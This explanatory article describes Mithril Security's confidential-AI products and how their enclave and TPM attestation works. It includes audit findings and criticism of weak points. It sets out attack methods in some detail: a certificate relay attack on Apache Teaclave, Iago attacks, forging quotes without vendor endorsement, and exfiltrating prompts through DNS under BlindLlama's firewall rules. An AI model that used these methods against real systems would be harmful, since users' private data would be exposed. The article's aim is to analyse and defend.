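# Daniel Huynh and Mithril Security's confidential-computing work: BlindAI, BlindLlama and BlindChat

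## The privacy problem Huynh set out to solve, and his case for secure hardware

Daniel Huynh co-founded Mithril Security, a Paris start-up, in 2021 to build open-source software for what he called confidential AI. The software was meant to let a company run an AI model on a user's data without being able to read that data, and to let the user check this before sending anything. Mithril built BlindAI, which ran small models on Intel processors, then BlindLlama, which served large language models on graphics processors (GPUs), and BlindChat, a chat assistant built on BlindLlama. Mithril was usually the AI provider, meaning the company that runs the model and receives the user's data, so it was trying to build a service that its own staff could not spy on.

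When someone sends a prompt to an ordinary hosted chatbot, the browser encrypts it with TLS (Transport Layer Security), which prevents anyone listening on the network from reading it. The provider's server then decrypts the prompt because an ordinary model can only compute on readable data. Huynh wrote in *Introducing BlindAI, an Open-Source, Privacy-Friendly AI Deployment in Rust* that the AI company renting the machine, the cloud provider that owns it, or a malicious insider can then see the data. His example was the voice assistant, which often sends recordings of people's conversations to the cloud for analysis.

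A second risk arises when a provider fine-tunes a model on its users' prompts, because other people may later be able to extract confidential details from it by asking the right questions. Huynh cited an incident at Samsung as an example in *Our Journey To Democratize Confidential AI*, but gave no details. The widely reported part of that incident is only that employees pasted confidential code into ChatGPT.

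Publishing the server's source code does not prove that the provider runs that code. A provider can release a version that keeps no logs and then run a modified copy that logs everything. Users cannot tell the difference, because they see only the model's answers, and both versions return the same answers.

### Enclaves, measurements and attestation

Huynh's remedy starts with a hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. The processor isolates and encrypts this region of memory so that its contents cannot be read from outside, even by the machine's operating system or owner. Inside the enclave, the data is in readable form while the model works on it. Mithril began with Intel's version, SGX (Software Guard Extensions).

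An enclave alone is not much use to a remote user. In *Confidential Computing Explained. Part 2*, Huynh asks how the user can know that the provider is using an enclave at all, and that the code inside has no backdoor. Malicious code in a perfectly sealed enclave can still send the data out, a problem Huynh likened to "Garbage In, Garbage Out".

The answer to both relies on a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software or data: a short string that a computer derives from the contents, and that comes out different if anyone alters even one byte. An attestation is a signed report of such measurements. With SGX the exchange runs roughly like this:

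1. The provider loads its server program into an enclave, and the processor measures the program.
2. The user's software asks for proof. The machine returns a report containing the measurement, with a signature that depends on secrets Intel has built into the chip.
3. The user's software confirms that the signature belongs to a genuine Intel enclave (in Huynh's simplified account, by asking Intel) and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
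4. If both checks succeed, the user's software sends the data over a TLS connection that ends inside the enclave.

The order matters, because a fake enclave or an altered program fails the check before the provider has received anything.

A matching measurement identifies the program but does not show that it is trustworthy. Somebody still has to read the published source code, compile it and confirm that the result has the same hash. Attestation makes open source useful again because it ties the code that outsiders can inspect to the code the machine is running.

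### Two separate claims

Mithril Security's *Confidential and trustable AI solutions*, the front page of the BlindChat documentation, describes enclaves as environments that "combine confidentiality and verifiability". These are different properties, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

Confidentiality means that the provider cannot read the data, and verifiability means that the user can check which code, and ideally which model, is running. A system can have one without the other. An enclave that runs unknown code isolates the data, but the user cannot tell whether that code copies every prompt to a log. On another machine, the user could verify exactly which program is running while an administrator could still read the data in memory.

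Verifiability is also useful when the prompt contains nothing secret. A customer who pays for a large model may want to know that the provider has not substituted a smaller, cheaper one. The customer can check this only if the measurements cover the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) as well as the server program.

### The argument for hardware

In posts from 2022 and 2023, Huynh argued for enclaves mostly by ruling out other ways of protecting data from an AI provider, each of which he found too weak, too costly or too slow.

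In *Mithril Security is supported by OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant to build Confidential AI*, Huynh accepted that some AI providers make strong privacy claims, but objected that nothing technical backs them up. Users cannot tell what protections the provider applies on its own servers, or what it does with the data later. Elsewhere he went further and described external AI as having "no privacy guarantees", which is too strong, because a contract is a kind of guarantee. A court can enforce it, and auditors can inspect the provider's practices. Relying on a contract also lets the customer keep full speed and a free choice of hosted models. A contract may well be enough for a firm whose main fear is that a large provider will deliberately train on its documents.

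A contract gives much less protection against an intruder or a dishonest employee, and the customer can seek remedies only after a leak, if they ever learn of one. An intrusion set Huynh thinking about the problem. He told AI Time Journal, in *Building and Leading a Privacy-First Startup*, that he had heard of a major health company whose data leaked because an attacker had compromised a partner firm. He wanted a way for the partner to do its work without seeing the data, and he saw no point in shaming it for the breach.

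Self-hosting removes the AI provider, so there is no outside company to verify. The customer runs the model on its own machines or in a virtual private cloud (an isolated part of a commercial cloud), and decides what to log and when to change the model. Huynh accepted that this helps privacy but objected to the expense and work involved. Engineers have to deploy and maintain the system, so non-technical staff can no longer adopt an outside AI service on their own, and the customer pays for expertise that a specialised provider already has. The customer also loses the economies of scale that come from many customers sharing expensive GPUs. It can only run models whose weights it can obtain, which excluded GPT-4, Huynh's example of a model that users of a hosted service should be able to consult privately.

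A bank with a machine-learning team might accept the expense, but a small clinic probably could not. Huynh's comparison doesn't mention that a virtual private cloud still runs on the cloud provider's machines. This would have helped his case, because he had listed the cloud provider among the parties able to see the data. Only a customer that owns the hardware avoids that exposure.

The remaining alternatives protect data with mathematics. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add or multiply encrypted numbers, and the user decrypts the result to get the sum or product of the original numbers. A neural network consists largely of additions and multiplications, so a server can in principle run one without holding the key. Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several computers. In the simplest scheme for splitting a number x, one computer holds a random number r and another holds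 x − r, so neither can work out x alone. Each computer can add its own shares separately, but multiplying shared numbers normally requires the computers to coordinate, and a neural network has a great many multiplications.

These methods have the strongest claim to confidentiality on Huynh's list. Homomorphic encryption doesn't require users to trust the server's processor, operating system or owner to keep their data secret, while multi-party computation requires them to trust the computers' operators not to combine their shares of the data. Neither method, in its basic form, proves that the server ran the advertised model, so verifying this requires additional techniques.

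Huynh rejected both on speed, calling them "thousands of times slower" than unprotected computation. At a thousandfold slowdown, an answer that normally takes one second takes almost seventeen minutes. He had studied both methods at Microsoft and written a tutorial series on CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme. But he gave no benchmark for the figure, which describes the methods in 2022 and may not hold today. The slowdown also depends heavily on the model, the scheme and the hardware. Work on homomorphic encryption continues. In late 2025 Mirror Security, a company from University College Dublin, raised $2.5 million for a homomorphic encryption engine aimed at AI workloads, according to Digital Watch's *Dublin startup raises US$2.5 m to protect AI data with encryption*.

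That left enclaves, which Huynh described as almost as fast as unprotected computing, though figures from Mithril's early years vary. The usual slowdown was around 20%, according to a promotional profile on HackerNoon from November 2022. Huynh told AI Time Journal that Mithril's server ran MobileNet, a small image-recognition model, at half its normal speed. A twofold slowdown adds real costs for anyone paying for the machines, but it is so much smaller than a thousandfold one that his ranking of the methods, as they stood in 2022, holds with either figure.

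In his post on the OpenAI grant, Huynh concluded that enclaves combine the privacy of an on-premise installation with the ease of a hosted service. The user installs nothing, uses a large model on someone else's GPUs, and has technical grounds for believing that the provider cannot read the prompt.

Huynh's argument is more convincing on ease than on privacy. A company that runs a model on its own hardware does not need the processor to protect its data from the machine's owner, because the company is the owner. An enclave user does need that protection, so secrecy depends on the chipmaker having designed the isolation correctly, on nobody extracting the signing secrets, and on the code inside the enclave being sound. Huynh's proposal moves the user's trust from the AI provider to the chipmaker and to whoever checks the code. That can be a very good trade, particularly for a customer who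 cannot inspect the provider, but how good it is depends on how well the hardware resists attack.

### From Microsoft to H Company

Huynh studied applied mathematics and data science at École Polytechnique and business analytics at HEC Paris. He first came across privacy-preserving machine learning at a Paris workshop in 2019. The following year, as an intern under the chief technology officer of Microsoft France, he compared homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation and enclaves. He then proposed starting a company to his friend Raphaël Millet, a consultant who helped banks adopt AI services. Millet had struggled to evaluate hosted products for banks without either weakening their security or paying for a substantial installation on their premises. Huynh, Millet and Mehdi Bessaa founded Mithril in April 2021, with Millet as chief operating officer and Bessaa as chief technology officer.

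Huynh wrote in *This Is Mithril Security* that the team had grown from 2 people to 18 by the week before BlindAI's open-source release. Nordic 9's *Mithril Security raises €1.2M in a pre-seed round backed by Auriga Partners* (2023) also lists Polytechnique Ventures, IT-Farm and a University of California, Berkeley incubator as investors. Huynh dates the round to 2022. Help Net Security reported in *Mithril Security raises €1.2 million to protect data privacy in AI* that Millet wanted to do for data held by third parties what HTTPS had done for the web. By then, Huynh had moved to California to look for customers in North America.

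Mithril changed products often. By Huynh's account, it moved away from BlindAI because SGX tied the product to Intel processors, which were too slow for the models Mithril wanted to serve. BastionLab, a tool for letting outside researchers analyse data such as hospital records without seeing individual entries, failed because its privacy method was complicated to build and few organisations were ready to share data that way. Mithril also shelved AICert, a system for proving which code and data had produced a model, for lack of demand. After ChatGPT created a mass market for hosted language models and a privacy concern that ordinary companies recognised, Mithril turned to BlindLlama and BlindChat.

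OpenAI supported this later work through its Cybersecurity Grant Program, which opened in June 2023. The grant was for open-source tools to run AI applications on GPU machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A Trusted Platform Module (a component that stores and signs measurements) would report which software each machine had loaded. OpenAI ran the program to support defence against cyberattacks. Huynh argued that Mithril's project served this aim because security teams would be slower than attackers to adopt AI if they could not safely send it their data.

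The company changed direction again in 2024. At a San Francisco hackathon that March, Huynh built LaVague, a program that turned plain-language instructions into code for controlling a web browser. After he released it, it reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News, and Mithril moved its resources to it. In its announcement, the company conceded that the focus on enclaves "has not borne the fruits we hoped for" and explained that as a start-up it needed a product with a market. It continued to work on AI confidentiality with partners such as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. As of April 2025, the newest article on Huynh's Hugging Face page was about web navigation.

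H Company, a Paris developer of AI agents, bought Mithril in 2024, according to Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (2025). The deal became public only in spring 2025, which is probably why some accounts date it to that May. The French Tech Journal's *La Machine #29* (2025) presented the purchase as a way for H to strengthen its work on autonomous agents, the field Mithril had just entered. But Charles Kantor, then H's chief executive, told Sifted that H had wanted Mithril for security and for people who knew that field, and that it was not using the web-automation technology in its products.

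## BlindAI: running a small model inside an Intel SGX enclave

BlindAI was Mithril's first product and the most direct application of Huynh's argument for enclaves. Its server, written in Rust, loads the whole model into an SGX enclave and runs it there. The client, a Python library on the user's machine, checks the server before sending it anything. According to Mithril's *Welcome to BlindAI!*, companies could run their own server with BlindAI Core or query popular models on Mithril's machines through the BlindAI API.

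### A "hello world" recording

A tutorial on Microsoft's Tech Community site goes through the procedure with Wav2vec2, a speech recognition model, and a recording of the words "hello world".

The developer downloads the model and exports it to ONNX, an open file format for neural networks and the only one BlindAI accepts. The export tool runs the model once on a sample input and records the operations. Wav2vec2 produces a score for every possible character for each short slice of audio, so the tutorial adds a final layer that picks the highest-scoring character. The enclave then returns a list of integers, which the client converts into letters.

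The server runs on an Azure DCsv3 virtual machine, which has SGX processors. One command starts the server and gives it access to the processor's enclave functions. The developer uploads the ONNX file, sends the recording as a list of numbers, and gets back "HELLO WORLD".

This shows that the model works but does not test the privacy guarantee, because the tutorial sets `simulation=True` both when it uploads the model and when it sends the recording. Mithril provided simulation mode so that developers could try BlindAI on computers without SGX. According to Mithril's *Fast, accessible and privacy friendly AI deployment*, an early guide to the software, this mode is only for local testing and offers neither confidentiality for data in use nor attestation of the code. The tutorial does start the hardware version of the server, so the model may well have run in a real enclave. But the client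 never checked this, and a server with no enclave would have returned the same transcription.

### How the client checks the enclave

With simulation turned off, the client asks for a quote, the signed data structure that carries an enclave's measurements. Mithril Security's *Secure Enclaves* describes the procedure, which needs some preparation. Building the server produces a file, `manifest.toml`, that contains the enclave's expected hash and settings, and the client library includes a copy. The server's machine obtains a certificate from Intel for its Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), a signing key that the processor derives from its own hardware. When the enclave starts, it generates a key pair for TLS, and the private key never leaves it. The exchange then goes as follows:

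1. The client contacts the server on a port outside the enclave, which it does not yet trust.
2. The processor produces a report on the enclave. The report includes MRENCLAVE, the hash of the program that the machine loaded into it.
3. Intel's quoting enclave, a separate enclave on the same machine, signs the report with an attestation key. The PCK has signed that key in turn. The signed report goes into the quote.
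4. The server sends the client the quote, the PCK certificate and the enclave's TLS certificate.
5. The client follows the signatures back from the report to the attestation key, the PCK and Intel. If they are all valid, the report came from a genuine Intel enclave.
6. The client compares MRENCLAVE and the settings with its manifest. It also checks for debug mode, in which the host could read the enclave's memory.
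7. If everything matches, the client opens a TLS connection that ends inside the enclave, and sends the data. If anything fails, it reports an error and does not connect.

The client also has to confirm that the TLS certificate belongs to the enclave in the quote. Otherwise an attacker could pass on a genuine quote with their own certificate. In the usual solution, attested TLS, the enclave puts a hash of its TLS public key into the report before the quoting enclave signs it. Lauverjat showed in *Identifying a Critical Attestation Bypass Vulnerability in Apache Teaclave* that the Python client for Teaclave, another SGX platform for computing on private data, did not compare the key in the certificate with the one in the quote. Mithril built a working attack that copied the attestation evidence into a new certificate and relayed the traffic, so the attacker could read and change every message.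 Mithril reported the flaw in June 2022, and Teaclave fixed it in March 2023, after Mithril warned that it was about to publish.

Mithril Security's *How does BlindAI protect your data?* warns that anyone who can alter the client's copy of the manifest can bypass the comparison in step 6. By default, that copy comes from Mithril, whose server the user is trying to verify. A user can avoid relying on Mithril's copy by building the server from source, which produces a fresh manifest.

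Mithril Security's *Verify blindai* proposes a test in which the user changes the server's source code, rebuilds it, and confirms that the standard client refuses to connect. It suggests adding a comment, which is a poor choice because compilers discard comments, so the hash might not change. Mithril left the guide unfinished, with a note between colleagues that the build script was not ready.

MRENCLAVE also doesn't identify the model, because the processor computes it before anyone uploads one. This hardly matters in the Wav2vec2 example, since the user supplies the model. When a company uploads the model, the people querying it know from the hash which server program is running, but they need other evidence to know which model it has loaded.

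### Keeping the trusted code small

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work as claimed for the protection to hold. SGX excludes the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones) from this base, so on the server it consists mainly of the processor and the program inside the enclave. With its main design choices, Mithril tried to make that program small and hard to exploit.

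Huynh chose Rust largely for memory safety. Its compiler rejects most code that could, for example, read past the end of a buffer and leak the data beyond it. He chose tract, an ONNX engine also written in Rust, to run the models. Its developers had designed it for users' own devices, so it contained relatively little code for an outsider to check.

The first version of BlindAI used the Teaclave SGX SDK, which lets developers write enclave programs in Rust. LambdaClass' *Secure computation in Rust* describes it as a wrapper around Intel's SDK, and the developer must split each program into a trusted and an untrusted part. By early 2023 Mithril had switched to the Enclave Development Platform (EDP), made by the security company Fortanix. EDP replaces Rust's standard library with its own version, and Fortanix explains that only this library copies data between the enclave and outside memory.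 A reviewer can therefore check those transfers in one place.

This helps because an enclave still depends on an operating system that may be hostile. In an Iago attack, the operating system answers the enclave's requests with false values chosen to make the program damage its own memory or reveal data. Mithril Security's *BlindAI Core Security Assessment* lists protection against such attacks as a benefit of EDP. Mithril doesn't seem to have published its full reasons for the switch, and the flaw it found in Teaclave's Python client was not in the SDK.

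Mithril took the same approach to web traffic. Ordinary web server libraries are designed for a trustworthy operating system, so Mithril used two small ones, tinyhttp and rouille, which contain no "unsafe" Rust (code that bypasses some of the compiler's memory checks). It accepted that they were slower than Hyper, the better-tested alternative, and expected them to have bugs that Hyper did not.

SGX also allows a client to accept any enclave that a particular company has signed, by checking a value called MRSIGNER. This makes updates easier, because new releases carry the same company's signature. Mithril rejected this approach because users would have to trust whatever Mithril chose to sign. Its client checked MRENCLAVE, which changes when the program changes, so users needed a new manifest for each server version. Mithril signed later enclaves with a dummy key, but only because EDP's launcher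 otherwise started them in debug mode.

### The Nitro option

Mithril later added support for Amazon Web Services (AWS) Nitro Enclaves. An AWS customer sets aside some of a rented virtual machine's memory and processing power, and Amazon's hypervisor uses them to run a separate virtual machine with no network access or permanent storage. The hypervisor also signs the attestation.

Nitro therefore hides the data from the company that rents the machine, but not from AWS. The user has to trust Amazon, its hardware and the operating system inside the enclave. SGX is meant to keep out the cloud provider too, so the user trusts Intel instead. Mithril pointed out that Nitro has the advantage of making the enclave's memory completely invisible to the rented machine. An SGX host cannot read the enclave's memory, but it can watch how the enclave uses it, and attackers may learn something from the pattern.

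BlindAI's hosted API ran the speech model Whisper on SGX by default, with Amazon's Nitro as an alternative. It offered the chat model OpenChatKit only on Nitro, so anyone using that model had to trust Amazon.

### Speed

Huynh's launch post gives times for three models on an Intel Xeon Platinum 8370C. DistilBERT took 28.4 milliseconds to classify a text, Facenet took 47.1 milliseconds to process a face, and Wav2vec2 took 617 milliseconds to transcribe speech. These times are short enough for many applications, although the post doesn't say how long the recording that Wav2vec2 transcribed was.

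The figures can't support Huynh's claim that enclaves are almost as fast as unprotected computing, because the post gives no times for the same models outside an enclave. His MobileNet result suggests that the slowdown could be large.

Newer measurements are more favourable to SGX. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran the language model Llama2 with and without SGX on the same kind of Xeon and measured an overhead of 4.8% to 6.15%. But their processors had special circuits for multiplying matrices, which the 8370C lacks, and the study used different software. The result makes Huynh's claim plausible for SGX in general but doesn't establish it for BlindAI.

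The choice of engine can affect speed more than the enclave does. In tests without enclaves, Chrapek and colleagues found that Hugging Face's software was 100% slower than Intel's at running the same model. They didn't test tract, the engine Mithril had chosen partly because it was small, but it may have slowed BlindAI more than SGX did.

Mithril showed that BlindAI's answers were right in at least one case. In *Deploy Transformers Models With Confidentiality*, Huynh ran a sentence through DistilBERT in both BlindAI and the original PyTorch software, and the scores matched to the four decimal places that PyTorch displayed.

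### Quarkslab's audit and the threat model

Mithril hired Quarkslab, a security firm with SGX experience, to audit BlindAI. The audit took 40 days between January and March 2023 and covered version 0.0.2 of a preview release that later became BlindAI Core. The auditors reviewed known attacks on SGX, defined a threat model and tested the server. Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023) reported one low-severity vulnerability, seven weaknesses they classed as informational, and nothing "critical or exploitable in the end".

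The vulnerability allowed a denial-of-service attack in which someone could upload models until the server ran out of memory. Mithril moved uploads to a separate port for administrators so that ordinary users could no longer do this. The server still couldn't move models to disk when memory ran low, and Mithril said that other attacks of this type remained possible. It considered availability out of scope, as Intel does for SGX. This is reasonable for a privacy product, since a crashed server does not reveal anyone's data.

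Most of the informational findings concerned error handling and BlindAI's third-party code. Mithril kept rouille, which the auditors had questioned, and took over basic maintenance of a data-encoding library that its developer had abandoned. It also defended using zero as the nonce (a number that should normally be fresh each time) when requesting a quote. It argued, citing comments in Intel's code, that the client would detect a forged quote anyway when it checked the signature.

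The audit did not cover the client, the hosted API or the Nitro version. Leaving out the client was a serious omission because the client performs the attestation checks. If it accepts a bad quote, the user's data goes to the wrong machine, even if the genuine server is secure. The Teaclave flaw was a mistake of this kind, in a system whose server worked correctly. Goudarzi and colleagues recommended hardening BlindAI's client even though it was out of scope, and one of their findings concerned a library that the client used to verify quotes. Mithril said it was considering a rewrite in Rust, but not as a priority.

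Mithril described the audit less carefully over time. In 2023, Lauverjat wrote in *BlindAI Passes an Independent Security Audit by Quarkslab* that the auditors had found "no major issues or vulnerabilities", and that nothing they found could compromise the confidentiality or integrity of user data. In 2024, Millet wrote in *Mithril Security Summer Update* that Quarkslab "found no vulnerabilities" and that the review confirmed BlindAI's security. Millet's first claim is wrong because Quarkslab found one low-severity bug. The second overstates the result more, because the audit covered a preview server and left out the client.

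Mithril Security's *Threat model* states the limits more openly. It assumes that the operating system is hostile and that the user trusts their own data and model. It excludes physical side channels (signals an attacker measures on the machine itself) and attacks that involve opening the chip. Physical attacks on enclaves have since become a practical concern. A recent example is TEE.fail, discussed in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

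Mithril scored five threats by multiplying impact by likelihood, each on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Threat | Score | Mitigation, according to Mithril |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaw in SGX or in other code BlindAI depends on | 15 (high) | Updates as soon as they appear |
| Side-channel attack | 15 (high) | Yes, by analysing the code for operations whose timing reveals secrets |
| Iago attack | 8 (medium) | Mostly |
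| Membership inference | 8 (medium) | None |
| Interception of network traffic | 4 (low) | Partial |

Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a particular person's record was in its training data. An enclave cannot prevent this, because the attacker only needs answers that the server is supposed to give. Protecting against it would require changing the model or its outputs, for instance by adding noise.

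### Why Mithril moved on

In *Announcing Blindbox, a Secure Infrastructure Tooling to Deploy LLMs*, Huynh explained that Mithril wanted something different because BlindAI was hard to develop and maintain under the constraints of SGX and accepted only ONNX files. That restriction made it awkward to include the steps before and after the model, such as turning a sentence into numbers. In the Wav2vec2 tutorial, the client had to prepare the audio and decode the result itself. A company with a complete application would have had to take it apart to use BlindAI. BlindBox, the product Huynh was announcing, accepted the whole application in a standard software container and ran it on AMD processors that protect larger environments.

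BlindAI was also limited by speed. It ran models on a CPU, which can be too slow for the job even when the enclave adds almost no overhead. In 2024 Millet called BlindAI unrealistic for large language models because it had no GPU support.

That judgement was sound for the large models he had in mind, but it holds less well for small models on newer processors. Chrapek and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama2 under SGX and generated text comfortably faster than people read. The 70-billion-parameter version did not reach reading speed in their tests with TDX, Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines.

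### AIGovTool

Mithril put BlindAI to another use in 2023, when it built AIGovTool with the Future of Life Institute. AIGovTool protects a model's owner from the customer who runs the model. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* calls the owner the custodian and the customer the borrower. The custodian wants to lease out a valuable model to run on the borrower's machines, without letting the borrower copy the weights or make unlimited use of the model.

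The borrower starts an SGX enclave that contains the server program but no model. The enclave sends its attestation to the custodian's server, and the custodian sends the weights only after confirming that the enclave is genuine and contains the code that enforces the limits. Before answering each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has some of their allowance left. A user who runs out can ask for more, and the custodian can refuse. The custodian can turn the model off altogether by shutting down its own server, which makes the enclave reject every query. Mithril demonstrated the allowance and the off-switch with COVIDNet, a small model for detecting signs of COVID-19 in medical images.

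Because every query needs approval, the borrower can't escape the limits by disconnecting the machine, but a network fault or a failure at the custodian also stops the borrower's service. The allowance only counts queries, so it can limit how much a borrower uses the model but not what they use it for.

AIGovTool also relies more on the security of the hardware than BlindAI did. A borrower who installs the enclave on its own premises has physical access to the machine, plenty of time to attack it and a good reason to do so, and BlindAI's threat model had excluded physical attacks. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) acknowledged that the system might not be deployable as it stood, because of its speed on Intel processors and "specific hardware attacks that need mitigation". The institute still imagined the United States leasing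 advanced models to allied countries in this way. In mid-2024 AIGovTool was still a proof of concept that ran only on SGX, and Millet was planning a GPU version for the end of the year.

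## BlindLlama and BlindChat: serving a large language model on GPUs

BlindAI ran on CPUs, but Meta's Llama 2 70B, the open model Mithril most wanted to offer in 2023, needed GPUs to answer at a useful speed. A confidential GPU, which can isolate its own memory and attest to its state, would have let Mithril extend the enclave approach to larger models. But Nvidia had none available when Mithril began its redesign, Millet recalled a year later. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, later described confidential Nvidia GPUs as "finally available through Azure".

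Mithril's workaround, BlindLlama, ran the model in an attested virtual machine, which is locked down and has its software measured and reported by a vTPM. Mithril called this an enclave too, but unlike with SGX, the processor does not encrypt the machine's memory. Mithril removed the ways its own staff could get into the machine and used the vTPM to prove that it had done so. The approach works with any GPU, but the cloud provider runs the software underneath and could still read the memory. In Mithril Security's *Trust model*, users therefore still have to trust the cloud provider and the hardware makers, but not the AI provider.

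### From a locked machine to a signed proof

A TPM is usually a small chip on a computer's motherboard, and a vTPM is a software version that the cloud provider's hypervisor supplies to a virtual machine. Both store measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). The process for version 1 of BlindLlama, as set out in Mithril Security's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* and its companion guides, goes like this:

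1. Mithril builds a server without SSH (the usual tool for logging in to a remote machine) and without logs that might record prompts.
2. As the virtual machine starts, it measures its firmware, boot loader and critical system files into PCRs.
3. A program called the attesting launcher loads the container that holds the model. The server adds hashes of its own code, the model weights and its TLS certificate to the PCRs.
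4. The vTPM signs the PCR values with its attestation key, which never leaves it. The result is the quote.
5. The client receives the quote in a "proof file", along with certificates that should link the attestation key to the cloud provider. It checks those certificates, then the signature on the quote, then the PCR values.
6. The client hashes the TLS certificate of its current connection and compares the result with the hash in the quote. If they match, it sends the prompt.

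Steps 1 and 2 serve different purposes. A machine with SSH enabled could also produce a valid quote, but its measurements would differ from those of the locked-down version, so the client would refuse to connect. As with BlindAI, matching measurements do not show that the code is sound, so Mithril invited reviews of both the server and the client.

### The relay attack

The comparison in step 6 prevents the kind of relay attack Mithril had built against Teaclave, in which a malicious server passes off a genuine server's proof as its own. A dishonest AI provider could attempt this by running one locked-down machine to supply proof files and an ordinary one to read prompts. Every signature and PCR value would pass the client's other checks.

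Mithril Security's *Attested TLS* explains how the certificate check prevents this. The genuine server's reverse proxy, the program that receives outside connections, creates the TLS key inside the locked-down machine, and the server records a hash of the certificate in PCR 15. If the attacker presents their own certificate, its hash won't match the one in the quote. If they copy the genuine certificate, they cannot complete the connection because they lack the private key. They can still relay encrypted traffic between the user and the genuine server but cannot read it.

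### How a register accumulates measurements

The scheme would fail if malicious software could run and then overwrite the record of itself. TPMs prevent this by offering no way to write a chosen value into a PCR. Apart from a reset, the only way to change one is to "extend" it, as 3mdeb (2020), a firmware company, explains:

new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ measurement)

The symbol ‖ means that the TPM joins the two strings end to end before hashing them. A register starts as 32 zero bytes. After measurements m₁ and m₂, it holds SHA-256(SHA-256(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂), so the final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers* that nobody can remove a measurement, because the hash is one-way. A malicious boot loader could add measurements after its own, but to hide itself it would have to find one that returned the register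 to the expected value, which would require breaking SHA-256.

The client can compare a register directly with an expected value only if the register's contents are the same at every start. A TLS certificate changes from one deployment to the next, so the server also sends an event log that lists the measurements in order. The client recalculates the PCR value from the log. If the result matches the signed value, the log is complete and accurate, and the client can check the individual entries.

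Mithril Security's *Quick tour for BlindLlama-v2 OpenAI* (2023), the README for version 2, gives sample values for a real build:

| Item | Sample value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 0 | f3a7e99a… | Firmware |
| PCRs 1, 2 and 3 | 3d458cfe… (the same in all three) | Other firmware-related measurements |
| PCR 4 | dd2ccfeb… | The kernel, the files it needs at startup and the small program that starts it |
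| PCR 12 | All zeros | Kernel command line |
| PCR 13 | All zeros | System extensions |
| Root hash of the application disk | 89ca5b62… | Containers, model and Kubernetes network rules |

PCRs 1 to 3 have the same value in the sample because the firmware recorded nothing in them except the marker for the end of its stage. Firmware adds this marker by extending its registers with the hash of four zero bytes. In an empty register, that gives SHA-256(32 zero bytes ‖ SHA-256(four zero bytes)), which is the value in the sample. The user therefore learns almost nothing from matching these three registers. PCR 0 does identify the firmware, but the firmware comes from Microsoft, so a match shows only that the machine started with the version Mithril expected.

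PCR 4 is more informative because it covers the operating system that Mithril built. If Mithril added a login service or changed the host's firewall, this value would change.

PCRs 12 and 13 record the kernel's configuration and any system extensions, according to the systemd project, whose software starts most Linux systems. An operator could use a kernel option to open an administrator's shell at startup, or an extension to add a program. Once anyone extends a register, it cannot in practice return to zero, so the zeros in these two also show that the machine started without such additions.

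The root hash comes from dm-verity, a Linux feature that divides a disk into blocks and hashes each one, then hashes groups of those hashes until one remains. Changing one byte of the model changes the root hash. The README says this hash represents the full stack, including the operating system, but also explains that it is independent of the operating system's disk. The user needs both the root hash and the PCR values.

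Even a matching root hash does not directly identify the weights that Meta published. Version 2 converts them into an "engine" for Nvidia's TensorRT software, and each engine works only on the type of GPU that produced it. To confirm that the disk contains an unmodified Llama 2, an outsider would have to repeat the conversion on the same type of GPU and get identical bytes. The README contains no guarantee that the bytes will match.

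### Version 2 and its network rules

Version 1 could run only applications packaged as Docker containers, which Huynh considered too limited for complex systems. For version 2, which OpenAI's grant supported, Mithril added Kubernetes, the standard software for running groups of containers together. The model ran in Triton, Nvidia's model server, on Azure virtual machines with A100 GPUs. In its guide, Mithril demonstrated the system with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the much older GPT-2.

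BlindLlama ran on Mithril OS, a minimal operating system meant to be easy to verify. In production mode it had no shell or SSH, and outsiders could reach only the services behind the reverse proxy. The developer built the disks, ran two scripts to generate the expected measurements, and included those measurements in the client. As with BlindAI's manifest, users of a ready-made client have to trust its expected measurements unless they rebuild the disks themselves.

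Mithril also relied on network isolation. It wrote that its rules would let data into the machine but let nothing out except the model's answer to the person who asked. But the host firewall rules it published also allow outgoing traffic to port 53, which DNS uses to turn domain names into addresses, and to an Azure service that gives a virtual machine information about itself. The DNS rules do not restrict the destination, and the firewall does not check the content. A malicious program on the host could therefore hide a prompt in a domain name and look it up, or send the text to port 53 on a server its author controls.

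The Kubernetes rules leave a wider opening because they allow the reverse proxy to send traffic to any address. TLS ends at the proxy, so prompts pass through it in readable form. The host's firewall would not normally block this traffic, since Linux handles container traffic under a separate set of rules.

This does not mean that BlindLlama leaked data. An attacker would first have to run malicious code inside the machine, and adding it to the disks would change the measurements. But the measurements cover only the software as it was loaded, so they would not detect an attacker who later exploited a bug in Triton. Strict network rules are valuable because they can contain such an attacker, but these rules would not have done so reliably. Users can at least verify which rules are in force, because the measurements include them.

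### What Mithril left unfinished

By late September 2023, Mithril had released an alpha of BlindLlama, which its roadmap labelled "not attestable". In *Welcome to BlindLlama!*, Mithril scheduled a beta with full attestation for early October and an audit-ready version 1.0 for early December. Until then, it told users not to send confidential information to the service.

Its announcements were less cautious. Huynh wrote in *Introducing BlindLlama, Zero-Trust AI APIs With Privacy Guarantees & Traceability* that the cloud provider endorsed the TPM's signature. But Mithril Security's quick tour shows the alpha client displaying a warning that the provider did not endorse it.

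This was a serious gap because, without an endorsement, the client can confirm that some key signed the quote, but not that the key belongs to a vTPM in Azure. A dishonest provider could create its own key, copy the expected PCR values from the published client and sign them, without running a locked-down machine. So although the alpha's attestation was supposed to exclude Mithril, it gave users no real protection against the company.

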